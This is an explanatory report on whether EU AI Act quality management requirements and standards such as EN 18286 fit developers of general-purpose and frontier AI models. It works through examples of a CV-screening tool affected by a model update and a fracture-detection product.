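# Do product quality management standards suit developers of general-purpose and frontier AI models?

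## What is a quality management system, and what does the AI Act ask of one?

A quality management system is the documented responsibilities, procedures and checks that an organisation uses to make sure that what it supplies meets requirements. Manufacturers have run such systems for decades, and the law requires them for some products, such as medical devices. Article 17 of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have one. A provider is whoever develops a system, or pays someone else to develop it, and supplies it under their own name. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes screening job applicants. In July 2026 the European standards bodies published a standard, EN 18286, on how a provider can meet Article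 17.

Many of these systems run on a general-purpose AI model, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. Examples are OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral. The Act calls large-scale risks from the most capable of these models systemic risks, and it puts extra duties on the developers of those models. Frontier developers are companies that develop models at or near the highest level of capability. Article 17 applies to them only if they also supply a high-risk system. They could still adopt quality management, or a legislator could ask them to. Whether that would make sense depends on how well a discipline developed for products like brakes and pacemakers suits a product with no single stated purpose.

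### Controlling the process

Quality management starts from the idea that a maker has to control how a product is made, because inspecting the finished product is not enough. Suppose one in a thousand infusion pumps, which feed a drug or fluid into a patient's vein at a set rate, leaves the factory with a faulty seal. An inspector who tests 50 pumps at random has a 95% chance of finding no faulty seals (0.999 to the 50th power is about 0.95). Testing every pump would catch that fault, but it would miss a seal that passes the test and cracks eight months later, or software that fails only after a rare sequence of key presses. An inspector who does find a faulty pump still does not know why the factory made it that way.

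An imaginary pump maker can show the parts of a quality management system at work. The definitions come from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public draft of the European standard. (CEN and CENELEC are the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standards, and they work as a pair.)

In the draft, a requirement is a need or expectation that is "stated and obligatory". One of the pump maker's requirements is that the pump must deliver within 5% of the rate on its display. A procedure is a specified way to carry out an activity. To check this rate, a technician runs each pump for an hour into a beaker on a reference scale and compares the weight with the setting. The technician's record gives the pump's serial number, the scale, the result, a date and a name.

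Some months later, the company has an audit, which is a systematic and independent check of the evidence against set criteria. The company's own staff can do it if they are independent of the work they check. The auditor pulls forty records, compares them with the procedure, and finds that in six cases the scale was past its calibration date. Each of the six cases is a nonconformity, meaning a failure to fulfil a requirement, even if the pump works perfectly.

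The maker retests the six pumps on a good scale, which deals with those pumps but doesn't prevent the same problem with later ones. The draft defines corrective action as "action to eliminate the cause(s) of a nonconformity and to prevent recurrence". The maker therefore investigates why the old scale stayed in use and finds that the calibration dates were in a spreadsheet that nobody had maintained since a colleague retired. It changes the test software to reject any scale whose calibration is out of date, looks for the same gap on its other production lines, and checks three months later whether the change has worked. Clause 9.6.1 of the draft requires much the same steps.

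This routine doesn't ensure that 5% is the right figure. If patients on a potent drug need 2%, a factory that follows its procedures exactly will still consistently make unsafe pumps. The main standards in this field differ a good deal on where the requirements come from.

### ISO 9001, ISO 13485 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO 9001 is the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) general standard for quality management, which any organisation in any trade can use. ISO published a new edition in September 2026. The standard aims at customer satisfaction. An organisation must identify its customers' expectations and the legal requirements, and show that it can consistently meet both.

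The pump maker would more likely use ISO 13485, the standard for medical devices. Many of the requirements are the same, but the main goal is a device that is safe, performs as it should and meets the regulations, rather than customer satisfaction.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages the AI it develops, provides or uses. A bank that buys a chatbot can follow it, as can the company that built the chatbot, and some AI developers are certified to it. The standard is about the organisation more than any one product. The organisation sets its own AI policy and objectives, then manages the risks to them. "Risk" here has the broad sense usual in ISO's management standards, the effect of uncertainty on what an organisation wants to achieve. In CEN-CENELEC's draft, it has the sense used by safety engineers, the probability and severity of harm to people, property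 or the environment. A biased hiring tool, for example, may pose little risk to its maker's objectives but a great deal of risk to applicants.

The European committee borrowed from all three. Headings such as "Management responsibility" and "Product realization" come from ISO 13485. According to notes in the draft, the clauses on management commitment, quality policy and objectives are modified from ISO/IEC 42001, with different criteria because of the draft's regulatory purpose. Two annexes map the clauses to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already follows one of those standards can compare its existing system with the draft. The draft refers to the 2015 edition of ISO 9001, which the September edition has since replaced.

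### The thirteen points of Article 17

The Commission's online copy of the law, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17*, lists thirteen aspects, lettered (a) to (m), that a provider's quality management system must include at the least. The provider has to set them down in written policies, procedures and instructions. They fall into four groups:

- Planning for compliance: a strategy for complying with the Act, including how the provider will handle modifications to its system (a), and the standards and other technical specifications it will apply (e). Where harmonised standards do not cover a requirement, or the provider applies them only in part, it must state what it will do instead.
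- Making the system: procedures for design, design control and design verification (b); for development, quality control and quality assurance (c); for tests before, during and after development, and how often to run them (d); and for managing data, from acquisition and labelling to storage and retention (f).
- Risk, and experience after release: the risk management system that Article 9 of the Act requires (g), post-market monitoring, which is the planned collection and review of experience with a product in use (h), and the reporting of serious incidents (i).
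- Running the organisation: communication with authorities, customers and others (j), record-keeping (k), resources, including security of supply (l), and an accountability framework that says what management and staff each answer for (m).

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would need, for example, a written method for turning "rank applicants for warehouse jobs" into testable requirements, a record of where its training data came from, and a plan for learning when the software has treated applicants unfairly. Someone in management would have to be accountable for each of these.

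The article names the subjects that the quality management system must cover but leaves their content open. A separate part of the Act (Chapter III, Section 2) sets the requirements for the AI system itself, including those that govern how accurate the ranking must be and how a human recruiter should oversee it. These requirements cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The quality management system is meant to ensure that the provider meets them and continues to do so. The arrangement is the same as the pump maker's, with the legislator supplying the requirements. Many of them are far less exact than "within 5%", so the provider has to work out what they mean for its own system.

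Under Article 17, implementation must be proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation but still as rigorous as compliance requires. A provider that already runs a quality management system under another EU law, as the pump maker does, may add the thirteen aspects to it. Financial institutions may rely on the governance rules of their own sector for everything except risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting.

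The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. It also lets small and medium-sized firms with no partner or linked enterprises comply with some elements of the quality management system in a simplified way. The Commission has not yet written guidelines on this simplified compliance.

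### The clauses of EN 18286

The clause numbers here come from the October 2025 draft of the standard because it is publicly available, while national standards bodies sell the final text. Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and definitions, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. The right-hand column shows which points of Article 17(1) the draft's annex links to each clause.

| Clause | What the provider has to do | Points of Article 17(1) |
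|---|---|---|
| 4 Quality management system | Identify the legal requirements, decide which AI systems the quality management system covers, write the compliance strategy, control documents | (a), (e), (k) |
| 5 Management responsibility | Set a quality policy and assign roles, including one that answers for approving risk controls | (m) |
| 6 Planning | Set verifiable quality objectives and deal with risks to the working of the quality management system itself | none |
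| 7 Support | Supply people, skills and time; communicate with authorities and others | (j), (l) |
| 8 Product realization | Manage risk, determine the intended purpose, derive requirements and specifications, verify and validate, manage data, write the product documentation | (b), (c), (d), (f), (g), (k) |
| 9 Operation and control | Keep track of versions, suppliers and changes; monitor systems in use; report serious incidents; deal with nonconformities | (a), (h), (i), (l) |
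| 10 Performance evaluation | Review the quality management system at planned intervals and improve it | none |

Clause 8 covers the product from idea to release. The provider first determines the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider then derives requirements from that purpose and from the law. These must be complete, unambiguous, consistent with one another, and possible to verify or validate. Specifications set out how the system will meet the requirements. Verification checks the system against its specifications, and validation checks that it serves its intended purpose. The provider must have written test plans for both, including numerical limits or another suitable measure for accepting a result.

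Clause 9 applies once the system is on the market. The provider must keep everything it makes or buys in, including training data and outside testing services, under the control of its own quality management system. It must report serious incidents within two days if they involve critical infrastructure, ten days if they involve a death and fifteen days otherwise.

As the table shows, CEN-CENELEC's draft links none of the thirteen points to clause 6, clause 10 or clause 9.6, which covers nonconformities and corrective action. Article 17 does not mention corrective action. Article 20 does, but there it means bringing a non-compliant system back into line, or withdrawing, disabling or recalling it. That corresponds to retesting the six pumps. The search for the forgotten spreadsheet comes from the quality discipline through ISO/IEC 42001, which supplied most of the wording. Anyone who claims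 to follow the CEN-CENELEC standard must still do this search, because clause 4.1 requires a system that complies with the whole document.

ISO 9001 requires an organisation to audit itself at planned intervals. The draft defines an audit and suggests that management reviews take audit results into account, but none of its clauses requires a provider to carry one out.

The draft also changes the definition of quality in ISO's vocabulary, which is roughly the degree to which a thing's characteristics fulfil requirements. It removes "degree" and adds "regulatory", so that quality becomes a "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". A note explains that this differs from ISO 9001, where customers' expectations also count. The draft also narrows "requirement" by excluding expectations that are merely implied.

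This definition is reasonable for a standard that exists to support a law. It covers health, safety and fundamental rights because the Act protects them, and a provider cannot offset a failure there by satisfying customers. But the definition does not rank products that meet the legal requirements, and it is only as demanding as those requirements. If the law does not address a hazard, a product can have that hazard and still have full quality. Anyone who wants to apply the standard to developers outside Article 17 would first have to specify which requirements would replace the Act's.

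### From request to Official Journal

EN 18286 is a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Legislators gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

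The quality management standard was the quickest of the set. It went out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment on a draft, in October 2025. On 30 October, CEN and CENELEC announced measures to speed up the work, according to Prickett's *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*, in the trade publication Compliance Week. Experts from the consumer organisation ANEC were involved from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

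Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks digital regulation, dates the approval of the final text to 12 July 2026. The European Commission then had to decide whether to cite it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, officials assess whether a standard accurately reflects the legal provisions, and only then submit its reference for publication. Digital Policy Alert dates the citation to 14 October 2026, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Parliament's researchers confirm the month, and as of October they count EN 18286 as the only harmonised standard under the Act, with the rest still in development.

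The process for developing these standards has drawn complaint. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who looks into maladministration in the EU institutions, called for it to be more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What the citation is worth

The legal effect of EN 18286 is a presumption of conformity, which is narrower than the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that "This standard changes everything". If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the Official Journal has cited, authorities presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. EN 18286 covers Article 17(1), with its thirteen points, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires a provider to draw up the technical documentation before release and keep it up to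 date. The draft also claimed to cover Article 72, on post-market monitoring, but the final text reportedly leaves it out.

In CEN-CENELEC's draft, the presumption of conformity with Article 17(1)(g), on risk management, holds only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9. The standard meant to help with that, prEN 18228, is still in development. The standards on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity are also unfinished, so a provider could follow EN 18286 in full today and have no presumption that its product is accurate or secure.

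In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission described the effect of citation more strongly, writing that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". In EU product law, though, an authority can rebut the presumption with evidence that a provider has fallen short. The standard is also voluntary, so a provider may meet Article 17 in another way, but it then has to show that its way is good enough. For most uses on the high-risk list, no outside body checks the quality management system before release, so providers will often use the standard to assess themselves.

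Developers of general-purpose models have no standard of this kind. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), the British standards body's page on the final text, describes the standard as primarily for organisations that supply high-risk AI systems. European Parliament Research noted that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. The Commission instead points their developers to a Code of Practice, which does not carry the presumption of conformity.

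## Why are general-purpose models outside Article 17, and what follows for systems built on them?

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. Chapter III, which contains Article 17, applies to AI systems with a high-risk use, while Chapter V applies to general-purpose models whatever their use. Under the Act, a model becomes part of an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on OpenAI's GPT models. The Act calls a company that builds a system on a general-purpose model a downstream provider, whether the model is its own or another developer's.

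### Two sets of rules

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. It followed EU product law, in which a manufacturer states what a product is for and authorities judge it against that purpose. According to European Parliament Research, the Council and the Parliament added the chapter, so the Act now regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities.

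The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) show why models would fit badly into Chapter III. They classify three recruitment tools differently, though all three could run on the same model, so an official who examined only the model could not tell which class applied. A tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter is high-risk. A tool that extracts the information in CVs and files it in a searchable database is exempt, because it has no material effect on who gets the job. A tool that helps a job-seeker tailor a CV to a vacancy falls outside the high-risk list, because the candidate runs it and the employer has no control over it.

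The intended purpose also matters after classification, because authorities assess compliance against it. A provider can measure how accurately a tool ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, but "accuracy" is much harder to define for a model that also writes code, translates contracts and answers medical questions.

These difficulties explain why the high-risk requirements do not apply to models, but not why model developers have no duty to run a quality management system. Legislators could have tied that duty to the developers' own obligations, as the European Parliament proposed in its negotiating position of June 2023. Under that proposal, developers of foundation models, roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models, would have had to set up a quality management system to ensure and document that they met their new obligations, with some freedom to experiment in how they did it.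 The final Act left this requirement out.

Chapter V contains other duties instead. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must:

- write technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, for the authorities to see on request
- give information to downstream providers
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

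Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model against security breaches, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

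Some of this overlaps with Article 17, which also covers testing, risk management and incident reporting. But Article 17 is mainly about how a provider organises its work, which Chapter V mostly leaves to the developer as long as it produces the required results. A developer could satisfy much of Article 53 with good documents that one employee compiled in the week before release. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice sets out more organisational measures, but only for models with systemic risk.

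### Could there be a harmonised standard for models?

CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of the quality management standard defined "provider" in clause 3.2.5 to include developers of general-purpose AI models. The wording comes from Article 3(3) of the Act, which uses one definition for both the rules on AI systems and the rules on general-purpose models. A model developer who read only clause 3.2.5 might wrongly conclude that the draft was meant for them.

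The rest of the draft, however, suggests that it does not cover companies that supply only a model. Clause 1 limits the draft to organisations that provide AI systems, and under clause 4.3 the provider determines which AI systems its quality management system covers. The essential requirements in clause 4.4.2 all come from Chapter III. A company that supplied only a model would therefore have had no system to include and none of those requirements to meet.

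The final text of the standard reportedly has a note that excludes model providers. A model developer can still follow the standard voluntarily, but would get no presumption of conformity for its model.

The Act does allow for a harmonised standard that would give general-purpose models a presumption of conformity. Under the current text of Article 40, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption applies to models that conform to the standard, as far as it covers the duties in Articles 53 to 55. The article requires the Commission to request standards for all the high-risk requirements, but for the duties on models only "as applicable", which seems to leave the Commission some discretion.

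The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment, and says that the standards now in development focus specifically on high-risk systems. It does not appear to have requested standards on models since October.

Until a standard exists, Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let model developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. The European Union describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" in the recitals to its 2026 amending regulation. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, and the Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

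A code of practice gives no presumption of conformity, so a developer that follows one still has to show in a dispute that it complies, although the code gives it a recognised way to do so.

### When a model developer comes under Article 17

If a frontier developer sold a recruitment assistant, it would need a quality management system for the assistant, as any other software company would. The same would apply if it built a tool to screen its own job applicants in the EU, because a provider can also put a system into service for its own use.

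The Act is less clear about general-purpose chatbots. A recruiter can paste fifty CVs into one and ask for a ranking, even if the developer never designed it for that. Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation.

The European Commission reads this definition broadly in paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines. If a provider presents a system as widely applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high ...". This applies particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use.

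DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It adds that the presumption may be hard to avoid, because many providers advertise their products for areas such as recruitment and public sector decisions.

If the final guidelines keep paragraph 12, the developers of the best-known chatbots may have to run a quality management system under Article 17, even though their products have no single stated purpose. They could avoid this by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all their materials, but they would probably lose customers in those fields.

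The Commission's reading is open to challenge. Article 3(12) refers to the use that a provider specifies, including its context and conditions, and a slogan like "helps with any task" specifies very little. But ranking applicants is a task, and an authority could reasonably interpret such a broad claim literally when the provider benefits from making it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and no final version appears to have been published by early December.

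Paragraph 12 is about systems, so a developer that supplies only a model, through a programming interface or as a downloadable file, stays under Chapter V even if it knows that some customers use the model for recruitment.

Under Article 25(1), a company also becomes the provider of a system someone else developed if it puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. If a chatbot's developer has properly excluded recruitment from its intended uses, for example, an employer that sets it up to rank job applicants may need its own quality management system.

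Under the 2026 amending regulation, if the same company or group develops both a model and the system built on it, the AI Office also supervises the system, with some exceptions. A frontier developer that builds a high-risk product on its own model would therefore usually answer to the AI Office for both the model and the product's quality management system.

### The two timetables

The duties on model developers start well before those on downstream providers. Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These later dates apply to both Article 17 and Article 25, which are in the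 part of Chapter III that the amending regulation postponed.

The European Union's regulation also has a grace period. High-risk systems lawfully on the market before the date in Article 111(2) can stay there without meeting the new rules, but the recitals explain that a significant design change after that date brings the full set of duties into effect. The recitals do not address whether a new version of a third-party model counts as a change to the design of a system that runs on it. The answer could determine whether many downstream providers have to comply at all.

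### Example: a CV-screening tool and a model update

Suppose a firm of thirty people in Lyon sells a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and recommends the highest scorers for interview. The firm wrote the interface and the instructions sent to the model with each CV, and it pays a large developer for access to the model over the internet. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the companies in such a supply chain into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The Lyon firm is an integrator, and the employers that buy its tool are deployers.

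The tool is high-risk. The draft guidelines include an almost identical product as an example of a high-risk system, even though recruiters can override its ranking. The firm could not avoid the classification by splitting the tool into a module that extracts facts and another that ranks people, because the European Commission treats AI components that jointly influence a decision about someone as a single system.

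Before release, the firm tests the tool on 2,000 old applications, half from men and half from women. The tool recommends 30% of the men and 29% of the women. The firm records the result with its other evidence and starts selling the tool.

Some months later, the developer updates the model and keeps the same name. The new version does better on most public benchmarks. On the firm's 2,000 applications, though, it would recommend 30% of the men and 24% of the women. If the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large in about one such test in 400. The firm doesn't know about the gap because it has had no reason to repeat the test, and its test report still describes the old version, which its customers no longer use.

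Under clause 4.4.2 of the draft standard, the firm must address seven essential requirements, and for some of them it needs information about the model. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum information that the model's developer must give the firm.

| Requirement | What the firm has to show | What Annex XII gives it | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | It has identified and reduced the risks to applicants | The model's intended tasks and acceptable use policy | Known failures that could affect applicants |
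| Data and data governance | The data are relevant and representative, and it has checked them for bias | Type and origin of the training data, and how the developer curated them | Results of the developer's own bias checks |
| Technical documentation | How it built the tool, including its use of a ready-made model | Architecture, number of parameters, formats, and how to integrate the model | The developer's evaluation results |
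| Record-keeping | The tool logs relevant events | The model's release date | Confirmation of which version produced each score |
| Transparency to employers | Employers know how accurate the tool is and where it fails | A general description of the model | Differences in performance between languages or groups of people |
| Human oversight | A recruiter can interpret a score and override it | Nothing specific | Evidence on whether the model's explanations of its scores are reliable |
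| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The tool is accurate enough, and copes with errors and attacks | Nothing specific | Test results, for example on CVs with hidden instructions to the model |

The second row also raises a legal question. Under Article 10 of the Act, a provider that uses techniques involving model training must ensure that its training, validation and testing data all meet quality criteria, while a provider that uses no such techniques must do so only for its testing data. The Lyon firm trained nothing, so it could argue that only its 2,000 applications must meet the criteria. An authority could reply that the tool depends on a trained model, whoever trained it. If the authority's view prevailed, the firm would have to answer for training data that it knows only from the developer's description.

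#### What the firm can ask for

Annex XII sets out the minimum information that a developer must give downstream providers. Under Article 53(1)(b), the information must also give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with the Act. The developer may still protect its trade secrets. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from these requirements unless the model has systemic risk.

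The Code of Practice has a separate transparency chapter with a standard documentation form. The form marks which items the developer gives to downstream providers and which only authorities can request. Developers that have signed this chapter also agree to answer requests for further information that a downstream provider needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days.

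The firm could use this to ask how well the model scores CVs in French. If the developer has never tested that, it has no results to send, and neither the Act nor the Code requires it to run the test.

#### Test evidence

It is reasonable for the firm to produce most of the evidence about its own use. It knows which jobs its customers advertise and what a good shortlist looks like, and a developer with thousands of downstream providers could not test every product. But the developer has results that the firm cannot easily reproduce, such as tests of how often the model follows instructions hidden in a document. Article 53(1)(a) requires the developer to record its evaluation results for the authorities, but Annex XII does not include them in the information for downstream providers.

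#### Notice of changes

The developer must keep its information up to date, which under the Code means revising the documentation for new versions of the model and keeping the old documentation for ten years after the model's release. This helps if the firm looks at the new document, but neither Annex XII nor the documentation form requires the developer to warn the firm before replacing the model, or to keep the old model available while the firm reruns its 2,000 applications. Some developers do both as part of their commercial service.

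#### Notice of defects

Another customer might discover that the updated model marks applicants down for career breaks, and tell the developer. If the model has systemic risk and the problem amounts to a serious incident, the developer must report it to the AI Office. The developer has no equivalent duty to tell the Lyon firm. The firm could argue that a known defect is a limitation of the model, and so belongs in the information the developer must keep up to date under Article 53(1)(b). That reading is sensible, but the article does not mention defects or set a deadline.

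#### What Article 25 adds

Article 25(4) is probably the firm's best legal basis for getting what it lacks. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies part of it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The 2026 amending regulation added "AI model" to the list of things a third party might supply, which makes clear that model developers are covered.

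The firm could use this article to ask for test results, advance notice of updates and prompt notice of defects. How much it gets will depend on negotiation, because the article does not list what the agreement must contain. A firm of thirty people is unlikely to change the standard terms of a company with millions of customers.

The exemption in Article 25(4) for free and open-source suppliers does not cover general-purpose models. A developer that publishes a small model for anyone to download may therefore be exempt from Annex XII but still need a written agreement with each provider that puts the model into a high-risk system, though it may not know who these providers are.

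Article 25(2) is more specific, but it covers a different situation. It applies when one company takes over as provider of another's AI system, for instance by turning a general chatbot into a CV screener. The original provider must then cooperate closely. Since the 2026 amendments, the article has spelled out that this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
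- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

This would meet much of the Lyon firm's need, but the firm cannot rely on the article because it built its own system on a model and did not repurpose the developer's system. A firm that did repurpose a chatbot would also have no claim if the developer had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Developers have another reason to write such exclusions, because under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines a clear and consistent one also keeps their own chatbot out of the high-risk class.

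The Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a notice about its plans. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The Lyon firm would want the guidelines to clarify whether an update to someone else's model can be a substantial modification, and what the model's developer has to tell the firm when it makes an update.

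## Can design control work for a model that has no fixed purpose?

Design control is the part of quality management that turns a product's intended purpose into requirements and specifications, then checks the design against them before release. The Lyon firm knows what its tool is for, so it knows what to test, but the developer of the underlying model cannot know every product that will run on it. The developer can still apply design control to behaviour it can describe in advance, though this is much harder for abilities it discovers only after training.

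Medical device regulators adopted design control because careful manufacturing cannot correct a bad design. The US Food and Drug Administration already regulated how factories made devices, but when it reviewed recalls from the 1980s, it traced a large share of the faults to design. In 1996 it issued a rule requiring design control for all but the simplest devices.

### The steps in the draft standard

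Under clauses 8.3 and 8.4 of CEN-CENELEC's 2025 draft, the provider starts from the intended purpose, sets requirements, reviews them, writes specifications, and then verifies and validates the system. The requirements must translate the law into explicit features that engineers can design for. They must also include any safeguards that the risk assessment calls for and allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must review the requirements before release, checking that they are documented, that they cover the law and that the system can meet them. It then approves them and records the result.

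Under clause 8.3.2.1.2, requirements must be complete, unambiguous, free of conflict and possible to verify or validate. The provider must also keep reviewing whether they are still appropriate.

### A fracture detector

A company that makes software to find fractures in X-rays could follow these steps fairly easily. The software's purpose might be to help emergency doctors find wrist fractures in adults, using images from ordinary hospital machines, with the doctor making the diagnosis. From that purpose, the company can work out which X-rays to collect, which specialists to ask for the correct answers, and how a mistake could harm a patient.

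The company could then require the software to find 95% of the fractures that a panel of radiologists agrees on, and to flag no more than 10% of healthy wrists. It would also consider misuse, such as a hurried doctor trying the software on a child, whose growth plates can look like fractures. To prevent this, it could require the software to reject images of patients under 18. The specifications would cover details such as the minimum image resolution, the score at which the software marks a fracture, and a check of the birth date stored with the image.

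The review might show that the prototype cannot meet both requirements. Lowering the score threshold helps it find more fractures but also makes it flag more healthy wrists. At the threshold where it finds 95% of fractures, it might flag 18% of healthy wrists. Management then has to decide whether to accept more false alarms or delay the release, and record its decision.

Verification would test the finished software on images kept out of training. Validation would test whether the requirements were the right ones. The software could meet all of them and still serve its purpose badly, for instance if doctors who see one marked fracture stop looking for a second.

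In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) count 240 AI-based medical devices that received the CE mark between 2015 and March 2020, over half of them for radiology. The mark indicates conformity with EU product rules. No standard covered AI in these devices, but European regulators understood them well enough to judge them because most had a narrow use and well-defined training data.

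### A general-purpose model

The developer of a general-purpose model might write that the model's purpose is "to help people with tasks in text, images and code". That is an intended purpose, but it is too broad to turn into requirements.

The draft requires accuracy "according to the intended purpose". The developer could set targets for translation, summarising and dozens of other tasks, but customers would soon use the model for tasks not on the list. Even for a listed task, the right target depends on who uses the result. A translation with one error in fifty sentences may be good enough for a hotel booking but dangerous for a medicine leaflet.

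Other parts of the draft also depend on the intended purpose. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from that purpose in a way the provider could expect. If the purpose is to help with any task, almost nothing counts as misuse, not even fraud. A developer can also verify that such a model meets its specifications, but has no specific purpose to validate it against.

Some requirements do not depend on how the model is used. A developer can require that nobody outside the company can copy the model, that a record shows which version produced each answer, or that the model refuses to help anyone make a nerve agent. The developer can write and review these requirements much as the fracture company would, although the last is harder to test.

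### The case that design control fails

Pouget and Zuhdi argued early on that conventional risk management standards assume a specific intended use and its foreseeable misuse. If a system gives medical advice on certain conditions, an assessor can evaluate it for that use, but the same system would have to meet different requirements if it ran job interviews. Without a particular scenario, discussion tends to centre on generic risks, such as hate speech or leaks of personal data. These risks are difficult to turn into verifiable practices, and much of the work falls to downstream providers.

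The standards in development have not removed this difficulty. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May draft of prEN 18228, requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk in the context of the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, but it does not specify acceptable levels. A company that sells fracture-detection software could decide how many missed fractures are tolerable, given that a doctor also looks at every image, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no comparably specific use for which to set a limit.

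The argument is weaker for the most severe risks, because a developer can study them without knowing what customers will use the model for. For example, it can assess how much the model would help someone make a biological weapon and design safeguards accordingly. The lack of a fixed purpose is a bigger obstacle for accuracy and bias, because whether an output is harmful can depend on the product it appears in.

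Another argument concerns the order of work in design control, where the maker decides what a product should do and then builds it. Pouget and Zuhdi note that engineers can break conventional software into simple components and check the intended behaviour of each one separately. Engineers do not write a machine learning system's internal operations by hand, so they have to test the system to find out how it behaves. The developer of a general-purpose model chooses the data, the size and the training method, and then finds out what the model can do.

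A fracture detector also learns from data, and its makers also have to wait for test results, but they know what to measure. Although the software may find 98% of fractures when they expected 95%, it will not have an unrelated ability such as writing malware.

The rules for frontier developers allow for this uncertainty. Under Measure 1.1 of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice, developers estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, whereas a pump maker decides the flow rate of its next pump.

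Design control is still possible when a developer discovers a model's abilities late. The draft requires the provider to approve the requirements before release, but does not clearly require the provider to finish them before development begins. A developer could train a model, discover that it is good at finding security flaws, add a requirement about who may use that ability, and test the new safeguard before release. The danger is that a developer with a finished model and a launch date will write requirements that the model already meets.

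### Stating permitted uses

A developer can narrow a model's purpose by stating what customers may and may not do with it. Makers of ordinary products do this too. A pump's manual, for example, may list the drugs the pump is suitable for. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, clearly and consistently excluding a use can also affect a chatbot's legal classification.

Exclusions are less useful for design control. If a developer bans the use of its model for recruitment, its engineers may not need an accuracy target for ranking CVs, but they still have no targets for the legal summaries, code and translations that customers may ask for. They also cannot ignore recruitment, because the draft's requirements must allow for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee a recruiter asking a chatbot to rank CVs. They would need a further requirement, perhaps that the model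 declines to rank applicants.

A list of supported uses would be more useful. The developer could promise results only for certain tasks, such as writing code in ten named programming languages, and apply full design control to each, while still permitting other uses. Customers would then know what the developer had designed and tested the model for. For the most popular chatbots, however, a large share of everyday use would probably fall outside the list.

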